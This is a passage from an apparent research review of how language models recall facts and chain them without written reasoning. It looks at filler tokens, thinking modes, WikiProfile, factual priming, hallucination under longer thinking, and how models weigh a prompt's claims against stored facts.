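Filler tokens give the model more computation but no more layers in sequence, since later tokens can use a filler token's results only in higher layers. Filler therefore can't send a late result through the earlier layers again, as back-patching does, and it doesn't put the bridge entity's name in the text. Writing out an intermediate answer does both, and these are its main benefits. Since filler does neither, its effect shows that extra computation alone can help.

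It is less clear how it helps. If recall is weak, the model might attempt it at many positions and combine the results. The model might also recall several possible second facts at once, before identifying the bridge entity, and so need fewer sequential steps. That would resemble the broad recall Liu and colleagues propose. Nobody examined the models' internal computations in this test, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

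Repeating the question helped about as much as filler, and the benefit of both grew smoothly as the prompt got longer. Repetition might also help because the model processes "What element" before "Tesla" in the first copy, but can use the first copy's "Tesla" when it processes those words again in the second. The similar gains from meaningless numbers suggest that this isn't the main reason repetition works. Both methods give the model extra positions after the complete question.

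A longer prompt could also help simply by signalling that the question is hard. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested this with Opus 4.5 on competition maths. The model scored 45.2% without filler and 51.1% with it. When the prompt promised filler but didn't include any, the score was 45.8%. Rows of dots and 300 words of dummy Latin worked about as well as counting. The gain evidently comes from the tokens themselves, at least in maths. (Researchers use dummy reasoning traces as a similar control when they test recall of single facts.)

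Filler doesn't always help. In the same study, 100 filler numbers cut Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated arithmetic problems from 53.2% to 31.8%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%. GPT-4 gained nothing from either method. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites results showing that filler also didn't improve the scores of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to show a measurable gain in Greenblatt's maths tests, and that gain came from repeated questions.

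Even when filler helps, it recovers only part of what written reasoning does. Opus 4 still missed more than two-thirds of the two-hop questions with filler, while Opus 4.5 missed about 3% of all the chains with CoT. Much of CoT's benefit must therefore come from something other than the extra computation that filler provides.

### Looking up the facts in a table

Greenblatt also tested how well Opus 4.5 could follow a chain without recalling anything from its weights. The prompt contained a table of every possible fact for each hop, such as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each eligible year. The model still had to give the final answer immediately.

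When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Without tables, it did worse on two-hop questions than Opus 4, which scored at most 31%. So the model can follow a three-step chain internally, and recalling the facts from its weights must account for much of the difficulty.

The control also makes the task easier in other ways. The tables use exactly the same wording as the questions, so the model can find each entry by matching strings, without having to recognise a description or turn an internal representation into a familiar name. The tables also contain every bridge entity in writing, which removes the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected between computing an entity and reading it. Testing tables with differently worded entries would show how much of the improvement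 depends on exact matching.

Another of Greenblatt's experiments narrows down which kind of recall is difficult. The models had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The question names the subject of each fact, so the model can recall either number without first recalling the other. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when the question was repeated five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right with filler.

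Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Opus 4.5's score fell to 7.3% and Gemini's to 36.0%. The extra fact is easy, and both models could usually compute the sum, but they had trouble recalling a fact from a number they had just computed. The harder questions don't use atomic numbers as starting facts, so the two sets of questions aren't perfectly matched, but this could hardly explain Opus 4.5's drop of nearly 80 points.

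Opus 4.5 recalled two facts at once and added them, so difficulty recalling facts from the weights can't fully explain the results in the tables. Problems arise when the cue for a fact exists only in the model's hidden states.

### Small models and facts in the prompt

Smaller models can fail even when they don't need to recall anything. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of text. Some were transformers and others were linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

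In the two-hop test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people, such as Ann, born in 1987. It then links three other people to them, for example by saying that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model has to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and random guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing, at about 50%. Every other model stayed within five points of chance. All the models could find a year in a short text, since they scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the largest transformers lost most of their advantage.

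Even 50% doesn't require much reasoning. If a model combined the facts on a share $p$ of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would score 50% when

$$p + \frac{1-p}{3} = 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.25$$

A model that always ruled out one wrong year and then guessed between the other two would get the same score.

Names match exactly in this test, as entries do in Greenblatt's tables, so exact matching isn't enough to make a two-hop question easy for a small model. Opus 4.5 had other advantages. It is a leading commercial model with extensive training after pretraining, and it was given the question and tables more than once. Allen-Zhu's models were only pretrained and answered without worked examples. The comparison can't show which difference matters most, but it shows that combining facts is a separate skill that ordinary pretraining develops slowly.

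This makes small models' scores on real facts harder to interpret. One of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models performed about as well as Llama 3.1 8B on standard benchmarks, and the similar Llama 3 8B answered most of the TFRKN questions correctly. If models like these can barely combine two facts given in the prompt, many of their correct answers may come from shortcuts. Allen-Zhu argues that models at this level probably do almost no latent two-hop reasoning on ordinary benchmarks.

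That conclusion seems too strong for models of this size in general, since Arora and colleagues' experiment with the Texas neurons showed that Llama 3.1 8B can use a bridge entity internally. A model might learn during pretraining to combine familiar kinds of facts without being able to combine arbitrary statements about unfamiliar people. This would fit the results from small transformers, which could use a second fact only if they had been trained on it in that position. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, so that models learn to combine facts while they are learning the facts themselves.

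### Models from later in 2026

Newer models can do much more without written steps. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long people need to answer questions that a model gets right half the time without such steps. This time was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The 43 benchmarks include maths, coding and puzzles, so the estimate reflects general ability without written steps rather than how well models recall facts.

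GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, broke with that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the benchmarks. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all.

The same analysis includes a test called n-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops, on which GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%. The post doesn't describe the task. If the prompt supplies the facts, as "lookup" suggests, the result shows that Astra can follow long chains but not that it can recall each fact from its weights. Filler couldn't improve Astra's perfect score on this test, but 500 filler numbers raised its score on competition maths by about 12 points, so even a much stronger model can apparently still use the extra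 computation.

Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tested stored facts more directly. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any response, and Astra never did worse than Sol.

Four of the questions form a sequence, each adding a step at the beginning. The shortest requires finding the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it.

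| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Having to supply Einstein's birthplace cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, and ignorance can't easily explain the drop because the fact is so well known. The length of the chain seems to matter, as it did for Gemini, though Astra handles longer chains before failing. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

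The evidence is informal. All four questions have the same answer, and asking one question 50 times measures how consistently a model answers it but not how well it handles similar ones. Guessing could also help, because most surnames have between four and ten letters, so only about seven elements are likely answers. Astra's 20% on the longest version may be no better than a sensible guess, although Sol's scores near zero show that models don't necessarily guess well. The higher scores on the shorter versions are much harder to explain by guessing.

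Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from a looped design, which runs hidden states through the same layers more than once. Looping also helped Zhang and colleagues' small transformers combine unpractised facts. It is uncertain whether Astra is looped, and Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* treats the idea as a rumour. If it is, Astra goes through more sequential steps to produce an immediate answer than its number of distinct layers suggests, and its scores are weaker evidence of what an ordinary transformer can do in one pass.

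## Switching written reasoning on and off for single facts

CoT can help a model answer a two-hop question without improving its recall. Once the model has written "General Motors", it has answered half of the Holden question and can process the name through every layer again. CoT offers neither advantage on "Who is the chairperson of General Motors?", which already contains the name and requires only one fact. If a model answers single-fact questions better after writing out its reasoning, the reasoning has probably helped it recall the fact. It could also have helped the model deduce the answer from other facts, or made it more willing to guess.

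Models with a thinking mode suit this test because the weights, and so the stored facts, are the same whether the mode is on or off. Switching the mode off doesn't always stop the reasoning, though. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking disabled still wrote out an explicit inference step in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer helped somewhat, producing bare answers about 40% of the time across five models, but accuracy fell by about 15 points. Any reasoning that remains in the "off" condition makes thinking look less useful than it is.

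### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but can't recall. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

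Two of the questions about each fact include the original article up to the point just before the missing name. The model either continues the sentence or answers a question about the name. Four more questions leave the article out. Two of these ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two reverse the fact by asking for the band. The model answers each question eight times, which gives the question a grade

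$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Partial and unclear answers don't count. The two central definitions are:

- A model encodes a fact if the grade is above 0.5 for at least one of the two questions that include the article.
- A model knows a fact if the grade is above 0.5 for all four questions that leave it out.

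Calderon and colleagues measured encoding only with thinking off, so that the model couldn't reason its way to the missing name. They measured knowledge with thinking both on and off. The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for four of their 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have a trained thinking mode, while GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 27B only received a prompt to reason step by step.

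| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 61.6 | 72.2 | 65.7 | 36.2 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 21.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Encoded, not known either way | 12.2 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 31.6 |
| Not encoded, not known | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 23.1 |
| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models at the time, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% of all the facts without thinking, and 11 to 12% even with it. For GPT-5, thinking therefore recovered

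$$\frac{21.5}{21.5 + 12.2} \approx 64\%$$

of the encoded facts that it didn't know directly. The range for models with a trained thinking mode was 40 to 65%. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 recovered 34% and Gemma 3 27B only 21%.

The two definitions set very different standards, which exaggerates the gap between them. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the article, and that the questions were independent. It would encode and know

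$$1 - 0.1^2 = 99\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

of the facts respectively, close to the figures for the best models, even though the article made no difference. Real questions aren't independent, since a model that can answer one wording can usually answer the other, so the distortion is smaller than this. A fairer comparison uses only the two questions that ask for the same name as the article does. GPT-5 passed both of these for 82.9% of its encoded facts without thinking. That still leaves about a sixth of the facts that it could complete in the article but not reliably state when asked.

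Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. Between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had encoded but couldn't recall grew. However, the larger model had encoded far more facts. Direct recall rose from about 6% to 47% of encoded facts, so recall also improved with size in this family.

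### What completing an article shows

The missing name isn't in the text given to the model, so a model that supplies it must draw on its weights. But half the articles have at least 100 words before the gap, and that much text narrows the possibilities. Calderon and colleagues selected names they judged hard to guess from the preceding text. "Bobby Paterson" is clearly hard to guess, but a city or a year would be easier, and stronger models are presumably better at guessing. Running the same procedure on articles about events after a model's training would show how often it can fill the gap without having stored the fact.

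A model could also have memorised the sentence without storing the fact in a form it can use to answer other questions. Niu and colleagues raised a similar doubt about knowledge neurons, which they think capture the words that go together. If so, thinking would help the model recall the name only if it produced text close enough to the original wording.

A model's failure to complete the article is also weak evidence that it lacks the fact. With thinking on, models with a trained thinking mode could answer questions about 5 to 20% of the facts that had counted as not encoded. The models may have inferred some of these facts, or the article may have been a poor cue for recalling them.

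Thinking recovered far more of the encoded facts than of the unencoded ones, which is also Calderon and colleagues' main evidence that it works through recall. But encoded facts are probably easier in every respect, so almost any kind of help would recover more of them. Their argument that no deduction is needed is stronger, because no other fact a model has stored about Love and Money would let it deduce the bassist's name.

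They also checked whether thinking only makes a model's answers more varied. If so, the model would answer more facts correctly at least once in eight tries, but not more facts correctly on nearly all eight. Both numbers rose in most of the models with a trained thinking mode. In the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, prompted CoT raised the number of facts answered correctly at least once but lowered the number answered correctly nearly every time. Mistral and Llama, whose KN Scores rose under CoT in the TFRKN study, also reasoned only because of a prompt, so their recall may not have become more reliable as GPT-5's did.

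### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. For the strongest models, many errors on rare facts seem to be failures of recall, although earlier research generally treated such errors as missing knowledge.

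Thinking added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones, which Calderon and colleagues take as a sign that it helps most where direct recall is weakest. But the popular facts had much less room for improvement. Thinking recovered 11.3 of the 15.4 points missing for popular facts (73%) and 20.1 of the 36.7 points missing for rare facts (55%). When the model failed to recall a fact without thinking, it was therefore less likely to recall it with thinking if the fact was rare.

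The reversed questions test whether the reversal curse also affects these facts. For example, the Wikipedia article mentions the band Love and Money before Bobby Paterson, while the reversed question asks which band Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again. With thinking off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the article's direction and 74% in reverse. This drop is much smaller than the near-total failure seen with invented facts, perhaps because real facts often appear in both directions in the training data.

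When the same questions came with four possible answers, the reversed ones were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models associate the two names in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. The multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can start from the band and check whether Paterson was its bassist, which is the direction it learned. A model with an association in only one direction could therefore pass this test.

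Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. It may help in the same way the options do, since a model that lists several Glasgow bands can then consider each one in the familiar direction.

### Counting correct answers over many attempts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines how thinking helps a model recall a single fact. It tests Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult questions on many subjects, and about 90% of the questions need only one fact. The questions from EntityQuestions follow four templates, such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

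Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a question is correct. If a model has answered $n$ times and $c$ of the answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the chance of picking $k$ answers that are all wrong. For a model that is right in 2 out of 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20%, the same as ordinary accuracy. With five answers,

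$$\text{pass@}5 = 1 - \frac{\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1 - \frac{56}{252} \approx 78\%$$

At large $k$, the measure shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all, even if it rarely does.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, often by more at large $k$, and it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of $k$. They infer that thinking lets models reach answers they otherwise almost never could. Varied guessing can also raise pass@k at large $k$, because a model that names many different record labels will sometimes name the right one. The researchers chose templates with many possible answers to limit this effect, but ordinary accuracy remains a useful check.

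Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helps more with the questions in SimpleQA-Verified that need several steps or some reasoning than with the rest. It should if it works by breaking questions into steps. But the set contains only about a hundred such questions, so their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

### Thinking without content

One way a thinking trace, the text that a model writes in thinking mode, may help is by giving the model more computation as the text gets longer. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with a dummy trace, "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model then answered as if it had written the dummy trace itself. Compared with thinking off, the dummy trace raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

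The improvement might come from thinking mode itself rather than the length of the trace, for example if the model had more training with thinking on. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a trace with "Let me think." written just once. The long dummy trace consistently gave a higher pass@k than the short one. Both traces were meaningless and used thinking mode, so the difference isolates the effect of additional computation.

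In one example, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With thinking off, it answered 2019, which is wrong. With thinking on, it correctly answered 2018, even though its real trace did little more than restate the question and plan a web search it couldn't carry out. It also answered 2018 after the long dummy trace, but got the year wrong after the short one.

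Greenblatt's filler tokens improved answers to multi-hop questions, possibly by helping a model link its facts. The dummy traces show that extra computation can also help with a single fact. As with filler, adding more tokens doesn't always help. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance generally improved up to 2,048 tokens and then declined.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that computation explains only part of the benefit, because even the best dummy traces gave a lower pass@k than real thinking. Computation may still explain most of the gain in accuracy when the model gives a single answer. They report accuracies with real thinking of 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, each on a subset that omits a few dozen questions. Whatever the model scored on the omitted questions, the dummy traces supplied at least three-fifths of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and three-quarters on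 EntityQuestions. Some of that could still come from being in reasoning mode rather than from the extra computation.

### Feeding the recalled facts back

Real traces also contain information. They seldom worked through a question in logical steps, but often listed candidate answers or related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these facts make the answer easier to recall, which they call factual priming. They tested this in four steps:

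1. A second model extracts the facts stated in a trace.
2. It removes any that only repeat the question.
3. It removes any that link the correct answer, or the answer the model gave, to the question.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers the question again with thinking off and the remaining facts in its prompt.

To control for the extra computation, they replaced the facts with a sentence stating that the context contains no factual information, repeated to the same total length. Real facts gave a considerably higher pass@k on both sets of questions, so the content matters as well as the length. Replacing the trace with the list of facts in thinking mode improved results further, and on EntityQuestions it matched full thinking with far less text.

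One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, its trace listed the kings in order up to the tenth, Birendra, and the filter removed the statement that he was the tenth. Given only the other nine, with thinking off, the model answered correctly. Given the meaningless sentence instead, it named the seventh king. This is a convincing example of one fact leading to another, but an unusually favourable one, because a list of nine kings in order is a strong cue for the tenth.

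The filter leaves in facts that mention the answer without connecting it to the question. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of the meaningless text. Seeing the right name may therefore explain some of the original effect, but not all of it. The experiment also doesn't show how closely the facts need to relate to the question. True statements about another country's kings would make a more demanding comparison than meaningless text.

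In a two-hop question, CoT completes a necessary step by writing the bridge entity. In priming, the model writes related facts that aren't needed to know the answer, such as the names of the first nine kings of Nepal when the question is about the tenth.

### False facts in the trace

Priming can also mislead a model, because the facts it writes in its trace may be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact extracted from the 100 traces for each question. They dropped traces that had no facts or had facts the search couldn't confirm or refute, then compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces that had at least one false fact.

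On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the traces without false facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of the traces with at least one. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Much of this gap could reflect how hard the questions are. A model that knows little about an obscure singer will tend to make false statements about the singer and to name the wrong record label.

To allow for difficulty, the researchers compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces that contained false facts and ten that didn't. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and fitted a straight line. Its slope was 0.86 for EntityQuestions and 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified. If the line passed through zero, a slope of 1 would mean no difference. With the slopes they found, such a line would mean that a question the model answers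 correctly 70% of the time without false facts is answered correctly about 60% of the time with them, a gap of 10 points rather than the 39 seen before allowing for difficulty.

Even that may be too much. Random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, and a rate based on ten traces has a lot of it. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 35 points, ten traces per question would lower the slope to about 0.9 even if there were no real effect. Many questions will have had more traces, which would reduce the error. The average difference between the two rates would be easier to interpret than the slope.

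Comparing traces for the same question still doesn't show that false facts cause wrong answers. The model might select the wrong author for a book early in a trace and then generate false details that fit that choice. That early mistake would cause both the false details and the wrong answer. To establish the cause, researchers would have to insert a false fact into a sound trace, or correct one in a faulty trace, and have the model answer again.

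Gekhman and colleagues also calculated how accurate the model would be if it used only some of its reasoning traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 30.2% with only traces that state facts, and to 31.3% with only traces whose stated facts are all correct. On EntityQuestions, it would rise from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively. These modest gains also suggest that most of the 39-point gap comes from differences between questions. A practical drawback of this selection is that a checker with web search could look up the answer itself.

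### Training a model to recall

If thinking helps recall, training might make it help more. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first measured how well existing models use thinking to recall facts. Forcing three models to leave their thinking empty lowered their scores on two sets of factual questions by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 45.2% on the trivia set TriviaQA with empty thinking and 60.1% with normal thinking.

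Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised factual scores by another 0.8 points on average across four models, while three of the four got slightly worse at maths. Ma and Hewitt infer that the models already reason as well as they can about maths but not about facts. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, doesn't fit this account, because the phrase improved its maths by 1.2 points, at least as much as it improved its recall.

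They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and did not constrain the model's reasoning. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On SimpleQA, which has much harder questions, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be chance.

The new traces were a little longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, but the reasoning in them didn't look better. Often the trained model just produced the right name sooner. For example, before training it wrote that Canada had never had a woman prime minister, and afterwards it began its trace with Kim Campbell. Ma and Hewitt don't report how the trained model performs with empty thinking, so the training may have improved direct recall rather than the use of traces. It may also have taught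 the model what kinds of answers trivia questions usually have, which would explain why the gain was largest on the set used for training.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, tried a more explicit kind of priming. They trained a model to write useful fact triplets, which a separate model with no extra training then used together with a few retrieved triplets. With Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 50.9% to 59.7%, but the same model reached 60.1% with ordinary thinking and no extra training. The reward also didn't prevent the first model from writing the answer into a triplet, so the gain doesn't show that related facts alone were enough.

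### More thinking and more false answers

Thinking can raise a model's overall accuracy while also making many of its answers worse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared five Qwen3 models' answers to the same TriviaQA questions with thinking on and off. Thinking corrected a wrong answer on 10 to 12% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 5 to 7.5%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.7% and 7.5%, a net gain of about four percentage points. Some answers would probably change between two runs in the same mode, so thinking may not have caused all of these changes.

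WikiProfile counts a fact as directly recalled if the model gets it right with thinking off, even if it gets it wrong with thinking on. The categories therefore show how much a model can recall in at least one of the two modes, which is more than it would recall with thinking always on.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models thought and found that longer thinking gave most of them little consistent benefit. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting without becoming more accurate. False answers often became more common, rising on SimpleQA by about 25 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B between the shortest and longest settings. Zhao and colleagues note that thinking can still be better than not thinking at all, so their results don't contradict the gains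 on WikiProfile.

Most of the new false answers, including 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's on SimpleQA, came from questions the models had previously declined to answer. In one trace, the model suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented sources that might confirm it, and ended up fairly sure of the year, which was wrong. Longer thinking had made the model more confident without helping it recall the fact. Two models gave fewer false answers when they thought for longer, but mostly because they declined more questions.

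Greater willingness to answer can't explain much of the improvement on WikiProfile, because the models seldom declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that thinking can't add information a model's weights don't contain. This limits recall, but if GPT-5 has stored 95% of the facts in WikiProfile, the limit is well above what it recalls directly.

The risk is greatest when there is nothing to recall. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about things that don't exist, and reasoning models gave false answers more often than other models did. The amount of reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain this, because GPT-OSS-20B gave fewer false answers at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. Reasoning models are also trained differently, so comparing them with other models can't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

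Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, avoided this problem by switching thinking on and off in the same 13 models. They asked about *Minecraft* features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, which most of the models should not have known about. When the models had no access to the wiki, turning thinking on made eight of them significantly less likely to admit that they didn't know, by 14 points on average, and made none more likely to.

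Many of the lost admissions of ignorance became claims that the feature didn't exist. In a related test that supplied older wiki pages, Qwen3 32B with thinking on gave copper horse armour zero protection because it was "not a recognized item in the game". The game had since added it, with four points of protection. The effect of thinking changes if such replies count as admissions of ignorance. Thakur and colleagues didn't tell the models that the game might have changed since their training, so some of the denials may have been answers about the version covered by their training data.

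## Prompts that contradict a stored fact

False facts in a thinking trace come from the model, but an experimenter can also put one in the prompt. The model then has two candidate answers, one stored in its weights and one stated in the prompt. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* tested such conflicts on two-hop questions and found that the neurons associated with a fact became more active when the prompt contradicted it. The researchers concluded that models become more confident in their own knowledge when the prompt contradicts it. The increased activity has simpler explanations, and the study doesn't report what the models answered.

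### The author of *Middlemarch*

One question is "Where did the author of Middlemarch pass away?" The bridge entity is George Eliot, who died in London. The researchers preceded the question with either an unrelated sentence, which they call a distraction, or a false statement about one of the two facts. The models had to answer without CoT.

| Sentence before the question | Fact it contradicts | Answer from memory | Answer if the model accepts the sentence |
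|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan works at Cornell University. | Neither | London | London |
| The author of Middlemarch is Jean Genet. | First hop | London | Paris |
| George Eliot died in the city of Atlanta. | Second hop | London | Atlanta |

The last column shows what each prompt implies, not a result from the study. With the first-hop conflict, a model that follows the prompt has to replace George Eliot with Genet, a French writer, as the bridge entity and then recall a different stored fact, that he died in Paris. With the second-hop conflict, it has to identify George Eliot and then copy "Atlanta" from the prompt.

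A fact's KN Score, the average activation of its neurons, was highest when the prompt contradicted that fact. Contradicting the second-hop fact also raised the first-hop fact's score, but contradicting the first-hop fact didn't raise the second-hop fact's score. The rise for the contradicted fact was significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test, but the effect may be small, because such a test can detect a very small rise with about a thousand questions.

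The added sentence could raise the score even if the model never detected a conflict. Its opening words, "The author of Middlemarch is", call for almost the same information as the single-hop questions that the researchers used to find the neurons. After "is", the most likely next word is "George", so the neurons that promote it should be active. The contradiction can't cause this activity because the model hasn't yet processed "Jean Genet". Depending on where in the text the researchers measured the activations, the opening words may account for some of the rise.

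The unrelated sentence doesn't control for the effect of mentioning *Middlemarch* or authorship, since it mentions neither. A true statement, "The author of Middlemarch is George Eliot", would be a much better control. If it raised the score just as much, the contradiction would not explain the increase.

Another problem is that the second-hop conflict names the bridge entity. Models readily repeat a name that has just appeared, which could be enough to make neurons that help produce "George Eliot" more active. The researchers suggest instead that the name prompts the model to recall who wrote *Middlemarch*. Testing a sentence that contradicts no stored fact, such as "George Eliot was a novelist", would show how much of the increase comes from the name alone.

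If the models had become more confident in their memory, they should have answered "London" more often, or at least given it a higher probability, but the researchers report only KN Scores for this experiment. It is quite possible that a model answered "Atlanta" while the neurons for "London" were unusually active, and experiments on single facts show how this could happen.

### How the two answers compete

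Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They looked for the cause of each answer in the attention heads, the units within each attention layer that separately carry information between positions. For each head $h$, they measured which answer it favoured:

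$$\Delta_h = u_{\text{Warsaw}} \cdot o_h - u_{\text{London}} \cdot o_h$$

Here $o_h$ is what the head adds to the hidden state at the last token, and each $u$ is the vector the model uses to score the corresponding word at the end of the forward pass. A positive value means the head pushes the output toward the stored answer.

In Pythia-1.4b, one of the 384 attention heads favoured the stored answer especially strongly. Yu and colleagues multiplied its output by −0.7 and ran the model on 62,992 combinations of countries and capitals. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, while the share that gave the stored capital fell from 43% to 4%. This shows that the head can control the answer, but not that it normally does, because the negative multiplier makes the head work against the stored answer. Pushing the model towards the stored capital was harder, and the share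 of answers that gave it reached only about 50%.

The words the head promotes most strongly are geographical. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to CounterFact, a dataset of many kinds of facts, the model gave both the stored answer and the prompt's answer less often. The head may therefore have more to do with naming places than with choosing between memory and the prompt.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a wider range of facts, in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The stored answer (here "Apple") ranked above the stated one ("Google") in only 4% of cases in GPT-2 Small and 30% in Pythia 6.9B. The researchers then took two of GPT-2's attention heads and three of Pythia's, and multiplied by five the weights that control how strongly the last token draws on the stated answer. After this change,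 the stored answer ranked higher in 50% of cases in both models.

More attention to "Google" leads the model to answer "Apple" because these heads lower the score of the word they attend to. They helped the stored answer mainly by suppressing "Google", and did little to promote "Apple" directly. A model can therefore return to its stored answer without recalling it any more strongly. Similarly, it can recall a fact strongly but still answer with a word copied from the prompt. In either case, KN Scores would be a poor guide to the answer.

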